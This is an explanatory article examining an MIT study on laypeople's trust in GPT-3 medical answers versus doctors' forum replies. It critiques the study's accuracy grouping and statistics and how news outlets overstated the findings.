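# Overtrust in inaccurate AI medical advice: the MIT study in NEJM AI and what it shows

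## What was the MIT study, and what did the January 2026 reports say about it?

In January 2026, news outlets reported that people trust medical advice from artificial intelligence (AI) over advice from doctors, and would follow it even when it is wrong. According to the reports, this was true of medical experts as well as the general public. The reports were based on *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a study from the Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the study, members of the public judged written answers to medical questions, some from doctors and others from AI.

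The AI in the study was a large language model, a program trained on text that writes answers to questions. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT. When the MIT group began its work, other researchers had already found that these models do well at medical tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had beaten the pass mark on official practice materials for the United States medical licensing examination by more than 20 points. In another study, expert judges compared answers to patients' questions on an online forum and found ChatGPT's better and more empathetic. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, the preprint of the MIT study, objected that only experts had judged the answers. A person who types a symptom into a chatbot at home usually has no expert at hand, so it matters how laypeople judge the answers, especially bad ones.

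Shruthi Shekar and Pat Pataranutaporn of the Media Lab are joint first authors. Their co-authors on the preprint are Pattie Maes of the Media Lab, Chethan Sarabu of Stanford Medicine and Guillermo Cecchi of IBM Research. The team wanted to learn whether people can tell a doctor's answer from an AI answer, how people rate the two for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and whether the ratings change when people are told an answer's source.

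### The three experiments

The team took 150 questions and the doctors' answers to them from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer questions from the public. It had a language model answer the same questions, and four physicians then sorted the AI answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. The physicians mostly marked the low-accuracy answers "maybe", so a low-accuracy answer is not necessarily false. The team then put together 90 question-answer pairs, 30 with a doctor's answer, 30 with a high-accuracy AI answer and 30 with a low-accuracy one.

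Each of the three experiments had a different group of 100 people. They were recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid volunteers, and most were aged 18 to 49. Each person read ten pairs picked at random from the 90.

In the first experiment, participants read an answer, guessed whether a doctor or an AI text generator had written it, and rated how sure they were. Two people failed the screening, which left 98 in the analysis.

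In the next experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants where the answers came from or ask them to guess. Participants judged whether each answer was valid, yes or no, and then rated how trustworthy it was, how complete and satisfying it was, and how likely they would be to look for more information, follow the advice and seek medical attention afterwards. When rating what they would do next, they were told to imagine asking their own doctor the question. The analysis covers 96 people.

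The last experiment, with all 100 participants in the analysis, repeated these ratings, but at the start of the survey the researchers told each participant that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. They assigned these source labels at random, so a participant could read ten answers labeled "doctor" when AI had written most of them. This was the only one of the three experiments in which any participants were told that the answers came from AI.

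In a small additional exercise, physicians rated the answers, and only some of them knew the source. The January claims about "experts" come from this exercise.

Most of the results are average Likert ratings, which here measure agreement with a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each comparison has a P value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if no real difference existed. Researchers conventionally call a difference "significant" when P is below 0.05. In the experiment without labels, participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 on average and of the high-accuracy AI answers at 4.58. P was below 0.0001, so chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. For their understanding of the questions, P was 0.43, so chance alone would produce differences at least as large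 as those observed about 43% of the time.

The P values in this study don't measure how large a difference is, so even a small P value can accompany a small difference. A large P value means only that no difference was detected, not that two things are equal. This applies to several of the study's most quoted findings, including the finding that low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers received similar ratings, with no significant difference between them. Each participant rated ten answers, and some people rate more generously than others, so Shekar and colleagues used a hierarchical linear model. This statistical method avoids the common error of ignoring that ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

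### From manuscript to headlines

The study was already old when it made the news in January 2026. The team had submitted the paper in June 2023 and posted a preprint in August 2024, whose longer title added that people consider the AI answers no less valid than those of doctors. NEJM AI published the final version on 13 May 2025. It is a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine* about AI in medicine, and some of the coverage confused the two.

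Press attention began in the summer. On 18 August 2025, the technology site ZDNET ran *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* (2025), with "even when it's wrong" added in the headline. ZDNET wrongly gave the journal as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the month as June. It described the experiments fairly fully, but ended with the broad summary that people, "even doctors", cannot tell AI medical advice from a human's. In October, the psychology news site PsyPost published a more careful article, *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025). It reported that low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers had received similar ratings, a weaker claim than ZDNET's headline. On 3 November, DHInsights published *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), which gave the correct journal and month.

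These articles described the experiments inaccurately in a few significant ways. ZDNET and DHInsights both wrote of "patients" in their headlines, but the participants were online volunteers who imagined being the patient. They had not asked the questions and did not have the complaints. DHInsights also wrote that 300 people had reviewed the advice without knowing its source. This was true of the first two groups, but the third was shown a source label, which could be true or false.

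In January 2026, eight months after publication, the news site NewsBytes and other outlets covered the study again, with no new experiment to report. Some of what they included did not come from the study. They quoted Dr. Darren Lebl of New York's Hospital for Special Surgery, who has said that many patients now challenge their doctors with something they got from AI, and that about a quarter of these recommendations are made up. VICE cites the *New York Post* as the source of the remark. Lebl had no part in the MIT study, and his figure is an estimate about what patients bring to the clinic, while the MIT figures describe ratings in an online survey. The reports also mentioned patients who were harmed after acting on a chatbot's suggestion, which is a different kind of evidence from both the survey and Lebl's estimate.

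The age of the language model is a bigger problem for a reader of the January headlines than the age of the paper. The AI answers came from a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT, so the study did not test the chatbots that readers in 2026 would naturally think of when told that people trust "AI" over doctors. Shekar and colleagues name this as the first limitation of their work. They still expect the findings to hold for later models, because these share GPT-3's basic design and training methods and can still produce false statements that sound confident. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments included only GPT-3.

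### The claims to be tested

The January reports made four claims that one can check against the study's numbers:

- People trust medical advice from AI over advice from doctors.
- Experts and non-experts alike rated the AI answers higher than the doctors' answers.
- Neither group could tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer.
- People would follow harmful medical advice from AI.

Much of the language in these claims comes from the paper's abstract. Shekar and colleagues wrote there that participants showed "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" in the low-accuracy answers, and that experts and non-experts both found the AI answers "more thorough and accurate" than the doctors', while still valuing a doctor's involvement. The third claim matches the abstract only in part, because Shekar and colleagues reported there that the participants, who were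 laypeople, could not tell the source of an answer, and did not extend this to doctors. ZDNET's article the summer before had already included doctors in this claim.

The claim that people "trust AI over doctors" can also mean either that people prefer AI-written text when they don't know who wrote it, or that they would believe an AI over a doctor when they know which is which. Most people who read the claim in a headline will take it the second way. The experiment without labels tests only the first meaning, so evidence on the second has to come from the experiment with labels.

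### What "overtrust" means

"Overtrust," the word used in the study's title, is a stronger claim than "trust." To overtrust a source is to trust it more than its reliability justifies, and to undertrust it is to trust it less than that. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's reliability.

Suppose a chatbot gives correct advice about skin rashes nine times out of ten, but about drug doses only five times out of ten. A user who believes its advice on both overtrusts it on doses. Another user, who ignores its advice on rashes because she has heard that chatbots make mistakes, undertrusts it on rashes. A user with calibrated trust would mostly follow the advice on rashes and would call a pharmacist about the dose.

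Overtrust and undertrust can both do harm, though the news is mostly about overtrust. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay by Yarza Navarro-Schär for the MIT AgeLab, a research group on ageing, begins with a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless before he ended up in intensive care with a severe blood clot in the lungs. If the allegation is right, he trusted the chatbot where it was unreliable. Someone who undertrusted the same chatbot and dismissed a correct warning could also end up in intensive care.

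High ratings alone therefore do not establish overtrust. The user who rates the chatbot's good advice on rashes 4.5 out of 5 has made no mistake. Likert ratings also can't be converted into levels of accuracy. A 4 for trustworthiness does not mean that the participant thinks the answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, and nobody can say which rating would have been correct. Comparing the ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers can reveal overtrust. If both get the same ratings from the same kind of reader, then the readers' trust is not following accuracy, however high or low the ratings are. The MIT team built this comparison into its material by separating high-accuracy from low-accuracy answers.

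The comparison with doctors, which supplied the headlines, is harder to interpret. A participant who rates an AI answer above a doctor's has overtrusted the AI only if the AI answer was no better. The doctors were replying on a public forum, and Hedrih points out that physicians tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily, so they were probably trying to be useful rather than to give the best or most thorough answer they could. One question printed in the preprint came from an American football player asking how to tape his hands and fingers to prevent injury. The doctor's reply is full of spelling mistakes and run-on sentences, but it warns that tape which rolls up into a tight ring can cut off circulation. GPT-3's reply is clean and easy to follow but lacks that warning. A reader could prefer it for its clarity without believing that machines know more medicine than doctors. Deciding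 whether the preference is overtrust requires knowing how good each answer was, which for the AI answers depends on the four physicians' assessments.

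## How wrong were the AI answers in the study?

The MIT study's claim of overtrust depends on how bad the 30 low-accuracy AI answers were. Someone who trusts an answer with the wrong dose of a drug makes a serious mistake. Trusting an answer that is right for some patients and wrong for others is a smaller mistake, and physicians may disagree about whether it is a mistake at all. The team's rule for sorting answers allows both kinds in the low-accuracy group.

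### From 150 questions to 90 pairs

Shekar and colleagues took 25 HealthTap questions from each of six areas of medicine: prevention and risk factors, conditions and symptoms, diagnosis and tests, procedures and surgery, medication and treatment, and recovery and wellness. They used the text-davinci-002 version of GPT-3 with its default settings. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was 0.7. At that setting the model can answer the same question differently each time, and the study has only one answer per question. Another setting capped each answer at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 190 English words, but most answers were much shorter. In the 90 pairs the team prepared for participants, the high-accuracy answers averaged 44 words, the low-accuracy ones 40 and the doctors' answers 47.

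Four general physicians from Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco each received a $100 gift card for rating the 150 AI answers. They knew AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter, since other physicians who didn't know the source rated the answers higher.

The physicians could rate an answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no". "Yes" meant that everything in the answer was accurate and up to date, and "no" meant that it included inaccurate information. "Maybe" was for information that is "up for debate or is very dependent on the situation", so it did not mean that the answer was wrong. For example, the statement that a daily aspirin helps to prevent heart attacks could be rated "maybe", because it is good advice for some patients and bad advice for others.

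The team counted a "yes" as 3 points, a "maybe" as 2 and a "no" as 1, and added up the four ratings, so an answer could score between 4 and 12. Answers with 10 points or more went into the high-accuracy group and answers with 9 or fewer into the low-accuracy group. Shekar and colleagues also put the rule into words: a high-accuracy answer has at most two "maybes" and no "no", and a low-accuracy answer has a majority of ratings at "maybe" or worse. The two versions of the rule usually agree, but not always:

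| The four ratings | Score | Group by score | Group by the rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes | 12 | high | high |
| yes, yes, maybe, maybe | 10 | high | high |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 10 | high | neither |
| yes, maybe, maybe, maybe | 9 | low | low |
| yes, yes, maybe, no | 9 | low | neither |
| maybe, maybe, maybe, maybe | 8 | low | low |
| yes, yes, no, no | 8 | low | neither |
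| no, no, no, no | 4 | low | low |

An answer rated yes, yes, yes, no scores 10, which makes it high-accuracy, even though the written rule excludes any answer with a "no". It doesn't meet the written definition of low accuracy either, because only one of its four ratings is below "yes". Shekar and colleagues don't say how many answers had this pattern. If any did, and the team used the score, the high-accuracy group included answers that one of the four physicians considered partly wrong.

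### What "low accuracy" covers

Of the 150 AI answers, 56.0% were high-accuracy and 44.0% low-accuracy. In whole numbers, that is 84 and 66.

Participants saw 30 of the 66 low-accuracy answers, and Shekar and colleagues don't say how they chose those 30. Any answer that scored from 4 to 9 counted as low-accuracy. That range includes an answer that all four physicians marked "no", but also one that a single physician marked "yes" and the other three marked "maybe".

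Even a single answer's score doesn't show what was wrong with it. A score of 8 can come from four "maybes" or from two "yeses" and two "noes". In the second case, two physicians found inaccurate information in an answer that the other two considered entirely accurate. The totals alone don't show which pattern was more common.

The difference between the groups can also be small. An answer with two "yeses" and two "maybes" is high-accuracy, but if one more physician changes "yes" to "maybe", it is low-accuracy. Shekar and colleagues list the small number of physicians as a limitation but don't consider it very serious, because they reduced the scores to two categories. For answers close to the cutoff, however, the reduction makes the problem worse, because one physician's hesitation is enough to move an answer from the group that people may trust to the group that they should not.

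News reports left out most of this. Digital Health Insights (DHInsights) described the low-accuracy answers as "containing errors or inappropriate recommendations", which was surely true of some, but an answer could be placed in that group even if no physician found an error in it. The 44% figure is the share of text-davinci-002's answers that fell below the team's cutoff, not an error rate for AI medical advice in general.

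### Two of the published examples

The preprint includes several of the questions with both answers. Shekar and colleagues don't say whether these AI answers were high-accuracy or low-accuracy, so readers have to work out what a physician might have objected to.

In one pair, the user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. HealthTap's *Lung surgery*, a list of related questions on the site, gives the user's age as 25. GPT-3 replied that the surgery "may improve subcutaneous emphysema, but this is not guaranteed", while the doctor's answer begins with "No".

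The doctor's answer is much better. Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, and according to Advocate Health, an American hospital group, it is unrelated to the emphysema that damages the lungs. Lung volume reduction surgery treats the lung disease. Surgeons remove a large area of damaged lung so that the rest can expand, and they do this only for severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or certain types of emphysema, according to HealthLink BC, a Canadian health information service. The shared name may have misled the asker and then contributed to GPT-3's error.

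StatPearls, a medical reference for clinicians, recommends treating whatever let the air in, after which the air usually disappears gradually. If the cause is a collapsed lung, treatment can include inserting a tube into the chest, according to MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's website for patients. The HealthTap doctor described this treatment and added that the swelling can take days to go down even after the lung has expanded again.

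GPT-3's sentence is still hard to place on the physicians' scale. A strict physician would mark it "no" because the operation is not a treatment for this condition. A more lenient one could mark it "maybe" because it is such a weak claim. StatPearls lists blebs (air-filled blisters on the lung) among the possible causes, so some kind of lung surgery might help an unusual patient.

The other pair of answers is to the offensive lineman's question about taping his hands. The "doctor's response" in the preprint combines two posts by the same hand surgeon, which appear one after the other on HealthTap (2013). He described taping a single joint, or "buddy taping" an injured finger to the one next to it. GPT-3 suggested taping the fingers together so that they can't move independently, and taping the palms to protect them from blows.

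GPT-3's advice on buddy taping is better described as "up for debate" than "inaccurate". Harsch's *How to Tape Fingers in Football for Linemen*, an article on the consumer website Livestrong, also recommends taping linemen's fingers together to prevent breaks and sprains. Livestrong is not a strong medical source, but the article shows that the advice did not originate with GPT-3. A physician could still object that buddy taping is for fingers that are already injured, and that a player with his fingers bound together may have trouble using his hands.

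The missing warning about tape that cuts off circulation is more worrying. Physicians rated accuracy and completeness separately, and this omission would count mainly against completeness. Shekar and colleagues say they added the completeness scale so that a physician could call an answer accurate but incomplete, but they sorted the answers by accuracy alone. The taping answer could therefore have gone into the high-accuracy group without its most important safety warning.

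### No one rated the harm

Besides accuracy and completeness, the physicians rated the difficulty of each question and the strength of each answer, meaning how definitive its advice was. Strength ranged from one firm recommendation, through a choice of options, to a very passive reply. The form included a reminder that an answer can be inaccurate and still make a very strong claim. It had no scale for harm, so the physicians did not record what would probably happen to a patient who followed the advice or how bad the result would be.

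The phrase "potentially harmful medical advice" in the abstract is the researchers' inference from low accuracy. The worry is sensible because some inaccurate medical advice does hurt people, but not all of it does, and accurate advice can also cause harm. The answer about lung surgery is poor, yet nobody can act on it without a surgeon, who would explain the mistake. The more likely danger is what it leaves out. According to StatPearls, air under the skin can be a sign of a life-threatening condition, such as a collapsed lung or a torn esophagus, and a reader who has just noticed the swelling would not learn from GPT-3 that it needs a doctor's attention. The taping advice could leave a player with a numb finger even if it were entirely correct.

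The team could have used the strength ratings to get closer to a measure of harm. A wrong answer that gives one firm instruction is more dangerous than one full of "may" and "possibly", because the reader knows exactly what to do. The low-accuracy group mixes these cases, and sorting answers by both accuracy and strength would have separated them.

The accuracy ratings also don't establish the abstract's claim that participants would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention" after reading the low-accuracy answers. The physicians rated whether an answer was accurate, not whether the person asking needed to see a doctor. One published question came from someone with constant headaches since a traumatic brain injury four years earlier, and another from the parent of a three-month-old with a cough. A participant who imagined being either of them and decided to see a doctor may have made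 a good decision, even if the answer was inaccurate.

### The doctors' answers

The doctors' answers in the study were much more modest than the consultations that headlines comparing AI with "doctors" bring to mind. In HealthTap's *7128007 cluster of spots* (2019), a doctor replying to a very short question explained that the public forum is free and that the volunteer doctors who answer questions have limited space. The limit was once 400 characters, according to InformationWeek's *Ask A Doctor*, and patients who wanted to know more had to visit a physician. The hand surgeon's first post about taping is about that long, and his next one opens with "Continuing".

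HealthTap members could also get several answers to one question. For the baby with the cough, HealthTap (2019) has replies from three doctors. One explained what a doctor might diagnose if the baby wheezed or breathed fast. Another told the parent in a single sentence to see a pediatrician if there was fever, distress or poor feeding, or if the cough persisted. The third, whose reply the MIT study used, said that a baby who feeds vigorously and is as active as usual is probably fine, and listed signs that would call for an evaluation soon. All three replies are reasonable, but they differ in tone and detail, so a participant's opinion of "the doctor's answer" could depend on which one the team picked.

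Some of the doctors' replies hardly answer the question. One person with headaches suspected occipital neuralgia, a nerve pain at the back of the head, and asked how to diagnose it. The doctor repeated the question, noted that the patient had been an adolescent or younger at the time of the injury, and recommended a primary care doctor or pediatric neurologist. GPT-3's answer was that no single test can confirm the diagnosis and that doctors rely on the patient's history, an examination and sometimes scans or nerve tests. The doctor's recommendation may be more useful to the patient, but a participant who rated GPT-3's answer as more complete was not misled.

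The researchers did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy before giving them to participants. In an additional exercise later, three of the four original physicians scored all 150 of these answers out of a maximum of 9, and the average was 8.12. That is about 2.7 out of 3 per physician, compared with at most 2.25 for a low-accuracy AI answer. So these physicians, who knew which answers came from doctors and which from AI, judged the doctors' answers more accurate as a group than the low-accuracy AI answers. This supports the study's central comparison, since it means that participants missed a real difference on average if they rated the two groups alike.

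They may not have missed it in every case, because the quality of the doctors' answers varied a great deal. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 1.58. If every doctor's answer had scored 7, 8 or 9, the standard deviation could not have been much above 1. Some must have scored 6 or less, which was the team's cutoff for low accuracy when three physicians rated an answer. To fit the published figures, at least ten of the 150 answers must have scored that low, and more if they didn't all get the lowest possible score of 3. Shekar and colleagues don't report how many of these weaker answers were among the 30 that participants saw.

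### Spelling and trust

Participants could also have rated the doctors lower because of their typing errors. The surgeon's taping advice contains "iif", "gt" and "circulaiton", as do his original posts. GPT-3 rarely misspells a word. In *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020) asked 301 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, which the MIT team also used, to rate the trustworthiness of short texts about multiple sclerosis from 0 to 100. The texts were laid out like posts on a health forum. Some participants saw a clean version of a text and others saw the same text with five misspellings, which lowered its rating by 8.86 points on average. In a later experiment with 100 participants, reported in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive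 Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the loss of trust grew with the number of errors.

Points out of 100 don't convert directly into Likert ratings, but the loss is proportionally equal to about a third of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Many of the differences in the MIT study are no larger than that. The effect on the MIT averages would depend on how many of the 30 doctors' answers had mistakes and how many mistakes each had.

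Shekar and colleagues checked whether the language of the answers could explain the ratings. They compared word count, emotional tone and a standard readability score, found no significant differences between doctors and AI, and concluded that they had controlled for language. None of these measures counts spelling mistakes. The readability score is based on the length of words and sentences, so a short sentence full of typing errors can score well. Participants reported understanding the doctors' answers less well than either group of AI answers, which suggests that the writing differed in ways the three measures did not capture.

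Comparing high-accuracy with low-accuracy AI answers avoids the problem of spelling, because the same model wrote both groups in the same clean style. The comparison also doesn't depend on how hard volunteers on HealthTap were trying. Its weakness is that GPT-3 answered each question only once, so the two groups answer different questions. GPT-3 may have done worse on questions that were harder or that medicine has no firm answer to, and laypeople would also find answers to those questions harder to judge. The physicians rated the difficulty of every question, but Shekar and colleagues don't report whether the two groups were equally difficult.

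## Could participants tell the accurate answers from the inaccurate ones?

The MIT team ran separate experiments, with different people, on whether participants could work out who wrote an answer and whether they could notice that it was wrong, and the results differed. Reports on the study tend to merge these two abilities. Digital Health Insights, for example, warned that as language models get better at sounding like medical experts, patients may struggle to tell accurate guidance from dangerous misinformation. But whether an answer sounds like a doctor wrote it is a separate question from whether it is right. A pharmacist can see that a dose is ten times too high without knowing who wrote the answer, and someone who recognizes ChatGPT's style may not know the right dose.

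### Guessing the author

In the first experiment, participants correctly guessed whether a doctor or AI had written the answer for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers and 50% of its low-accuracy ones. With two options, random guessing would also have been right about 50% of the time.

The P value of 0.65 compares the three percentages with one another, not with the 50% expected by chance. Each percentage comes from roughly 300 guesses and could easily be a few points off, so participants may have had a very slight ability to recognize AI text, but they clearly couldn't do it reliably. Shekar and colleagues don't give results for individual answers, so the averages could hide some that nearly everyone attributed correctly and others that nearly everyone got wrong.

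Participants were also much too confident in their guesses. On a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), their average confidence was between 3.77 and 4.02 for every type of answer, whether they had guessed right or wrong. Their confidence therefore didn't help show whether a guess was correct.

Clarity might have helped participants tell the AI answers from the doctors' answers. They rated their understanding of the AI answers at 4.53 (high accuracy) and 4.56 (low accuracy), compared with 4.32 for the doctors' answers, a significant difference. Either they didn't connect clear writing with AI, or some took it as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a good doctor. Clarity couldn't help them judge accuracy either, because they found the low-accuracy answers just as easy to understand as the high-accuracy ones.

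The 50% result applies to short answers from GPT-3, and people can do far better with other material. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about drug treatment. Its three evaluators, who had different levels of expertise, correctly identified 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 ChatGPT answers as AI-written. Length probably made many of them easier to recognize, since the median was 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the physicians. The answers in the MIT study were much shorter and all about the same length.

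Two investigators who had no other part in the study checked the drug answers for mistakes, one reading the physicians' answers and the other ChatGPT's. The evaluators guessed authorship almost perfectly, but their guesses couldn't have shown which answers contained mistakes.

*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) poses a hypothesis, still to be tested, that people's trust in AI-written health advice is linked to their ability to recognize it. It also cites earlier work, outside health, in which training people to recognize machine-written text did not significantly improve their guesses.

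The first MIT experiment can't show whether people notice errors, because nobody asked the participants whether the answers were right. There is at most a weak hint that they didn't notice. If participants had spotted mistakes and taken them as a sign of AI, they should have identified the low-accuracy answers as AI-generated more often than the high-accuracy ones, and they didn't. But a participant who noticed a mistake could just as well have blamed a careless doctor.

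### Judging the answers

The experiment without labels, in which participants judged the answers themselves, is a more direct test. The average results were:

| Type of answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete and satisfactory (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |

Participants rated only the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers, with P values of about 0.01 for validity, 0.005 for trust and 0.004 for completeness. The low-accuracy answers also had higher average ratings than the doctors' answers, but with P values of 0.28, 0.16 and 0.18, so chance could explain these differences. The preprint states in a heading that people deemed the low-accuracy answers "more trustworthy", but acknowledges in the text below it that the difference was not significant.

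Participants also rated the accurate AI answers higher than the inaccurate ones for validity (95% against 87%), trust (4.26 against 4.06) and completeness (4.03 against 3.77), but none of these differences was significant (P = 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18). The lack of significant differences is the main evidence for the claim that people can't tell good AI advice from bad, but the accurate answers' higher scores on every measure weaken that evidence.

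Part of the trouble is that the survey asked "Is this a valid response?" and the published questionnaire doesn't define "valid". Some participants may have taken it to mean medically correct, and others to mean a sensible reply to the question. The answer about lung surgery could count as valid in the second sense because it addresses what the person asked. This objection applies less to the trust ratings, but they showed the same modest gap.

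### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Readers can use the published figures to check roughly whether participants judged the two groups of AI answers alike or whether the study was too small to show a difference.

Shekar and colleagues compared three pairs of answer types on each measure. Because each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive, they used a sequential Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three P values by three and the next smallest by two. For validity, the comparison between high- and low-accuracy answers had the middle P value. Its corrected value was 0.12, so the uncorrected value was about 0.06, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The correction is good practice, but a result this close to the cutoff is poor evidence that no difference exists.

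The observed gap in validity was 8 percentage points, but that P value implies that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. This range is approximate because it is calculated from rounded averages. The study therefore leaves open whether participants noticed no difference or rejected far more of the low-accuracy answers than of the high-accuracy ones.

The range is wide because the experiment had only 30 answers of each type. Participants gave about 300 ratings per type, but each answer got only about 8 to 12, and ratings of the same answer tend to be similar. If three or four of the 30 low-accuracy answers happened to be unusually convincing, recruiting another thousand participants would show more precisely how convincing those answers were, but it would not make them typical of GPT-3's mistakes. The team's statistical model allows for this by treating both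 the answers and the participants as samples from larger populations. Wrongly treating all the ratings as independent would give the same 8-point gap a P value below 0.001.

An equivalence test would have addressed the claim of "no difference" directly. Before collecting data, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, say 5 percentage points. They can conclude that people judge the two kinds of answer practically alike only if the whole range of plausible differences lies within 5 points of zero. The MIT results would fail this test even with a limit of 10 points, because the data are compatible with gaps of around 15. The study therefore doesn't establish whether participants could tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

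The experiment with source labels found a gap of about the same size in a different group of participants. Under each of the three labels, they judged 95 to 96% of the high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 86 to 90% of the low-accuracy ones. They also rated the accurate answers higher for trust and completeness under every label. Shekar and colleagues report no test of this gap, but the accurate answers would be unlikely to score higher every time by chance. Participants probably responded to some difference between the two groups of answers. It is less certain that this would happen with other answers, because both experiments drew on the same 30 of each type.

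### How big was the difference?

Even if the difference is real, it is small. The average trust ratings for accurate and inaccurate answers differed by 0.20 points, and individual ratings typically varied by about one point around their average. Dividing the difference by this spread gives an effect size of about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. The effect size for completeness is about the same.

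If the ratings followed a bell curve, 0.2 would mean that a randomly chosen rating of a high-accuracy answer is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a low-accuracy answer about 56% of the time. With no difference between the two sets of ratings, it would be 50%.

The trust gap between GPT-3's high-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers was 0.4 standard deviations, about twice the gap between GPT-3's high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers. The doctors' spelling mistakes may explain some of this.

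### A signal-detection calculation

Someone who accepts a bad medical answer may be unable to see anything wrong with it, or may have a slight doubt and accept it anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, separates these two possibilities. Similarly, a smoke alarm may stay silent during a fire because its sensor is bad, or because it is set to go off only when there is a lot of smoke.

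For the MIT study, one can treat "not valid" as raising the alarm. An alarm about a low-accuracy answer is a hit, and an alarm about a high-accuracy answer is a false alarm. The percentages from the experiment without labels would give these results for 100 answers of each type:

| | Participant says "not valid" | Participant says "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 low-accuracy answers | 13 (hits) | 87 (misses) |
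| 100 high-accuracy answers | 5 (false alarms) | 95 (correct acceptances) |

The next step is to convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, and lower rates have negative scores. The z-score is about −1.13 for 13% and about −1.64 for 5%.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people tell the two kinds of answer apart. It is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate:

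d′ = −1.13 − (−1.64) ≈ 0.5

A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, measures how readily they raise the alarm. It is the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed:

c = −(−1.13 − 1.64) / 2 ≈ 1.4

A c of 0 means participants leaned neither way. A positive c here means they leaned towards accepting answers, and 1.4 is a strong leaning.

Participants were poor at telling the answers apart (d′ of 0.5), but that can't by itself explain why they accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers. With the same d′ and no bias toward accepting or flagging answers, they would have flagged about 60% of the low-accuracy answers and 40% of the high-accuracy ones. They actually flagged 13% and 5%, accepting nearly all the answers of both kinds.

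*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of whether people can recognize AI-generated videos, used the same two measures. Its participants had an average sensitivity of 0.66, not far above the MIT figure, but their criterion was only 0.02. The difference in criterion may arise because "yes" is the easy reply when a survey shows a medical answer and asks whether it is valid, whereas neither "human-made" nor "AI-generated" is an obvious default.

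When the same formula is applied to how well participants in the MIT study guessed the author, with AI authorship as the signal, d′ is about 0.04, or practically zero. Participants may therefore have been a little better at detecting poor answers than AI-written ones, although different people did the two tasks.

Participants called 19% of the doctors' answers not valid, compared with 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, even though the physicians who knew the sources had rated the doctors' answers as more accurate on average. If "not valid" judgments of doctors' answers are counted as the false alarms, d′ falls to about −0.25. However, the difference between 19% and 13% was not significant, and some of the doctors' answers were poor too.

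Shekar and colleagues did not report any of these values, which are calculated from pooled percentages. Researchers normally calculate d′ and c for each person and then average them. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, each participant judged 18 videos, and the researchers still had to adjust the rates to avoid the infinite values that occur when someone flags all or none of the videos of one kind. Each MIT participant saw only three or four answers of each type, so many would have flagged none. Pooling people who differ in how readily they flag answers usually makes sensitivity look somewhat lower than it is. The d′ of 0.5 is also no more certain than the 8-point gap it is based on.

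"Miss" is a harsh word for accepting an answer that most of the physicians had only marked "maybe". Leaning towards acceptance is also not foolish in itself, because someone who usually gets decent answers would waste a lot of effort by doubting all of them. It becomes dangerous when the occasional bad answer is about a serious symptom such as chest pain.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult, non-medical factual questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. People relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. This looks more like a greater willingness to accept answers than a better ability to tell right from wrong.

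### Do people do better with newer chatbots?

Experiments suggest that people without expertise can recognize some crude errors in a chatbot's medical advice, though they may have little ability to recognize subtle ones. Before these experiments, Marvin Kopka, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, had said more broadly that people without expertise have "no way to judge" whether a chatbot's output is correct. He was quoted in *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, a Live Science article on bad advice from medical chatbots.

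Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. An AI tool had written three exchanges for each problem, two with accurate advice and one with inaccurate advice. Participants knew that the advice came from a chatbot and rated on a seven-point scale whether they thought it was accurate.

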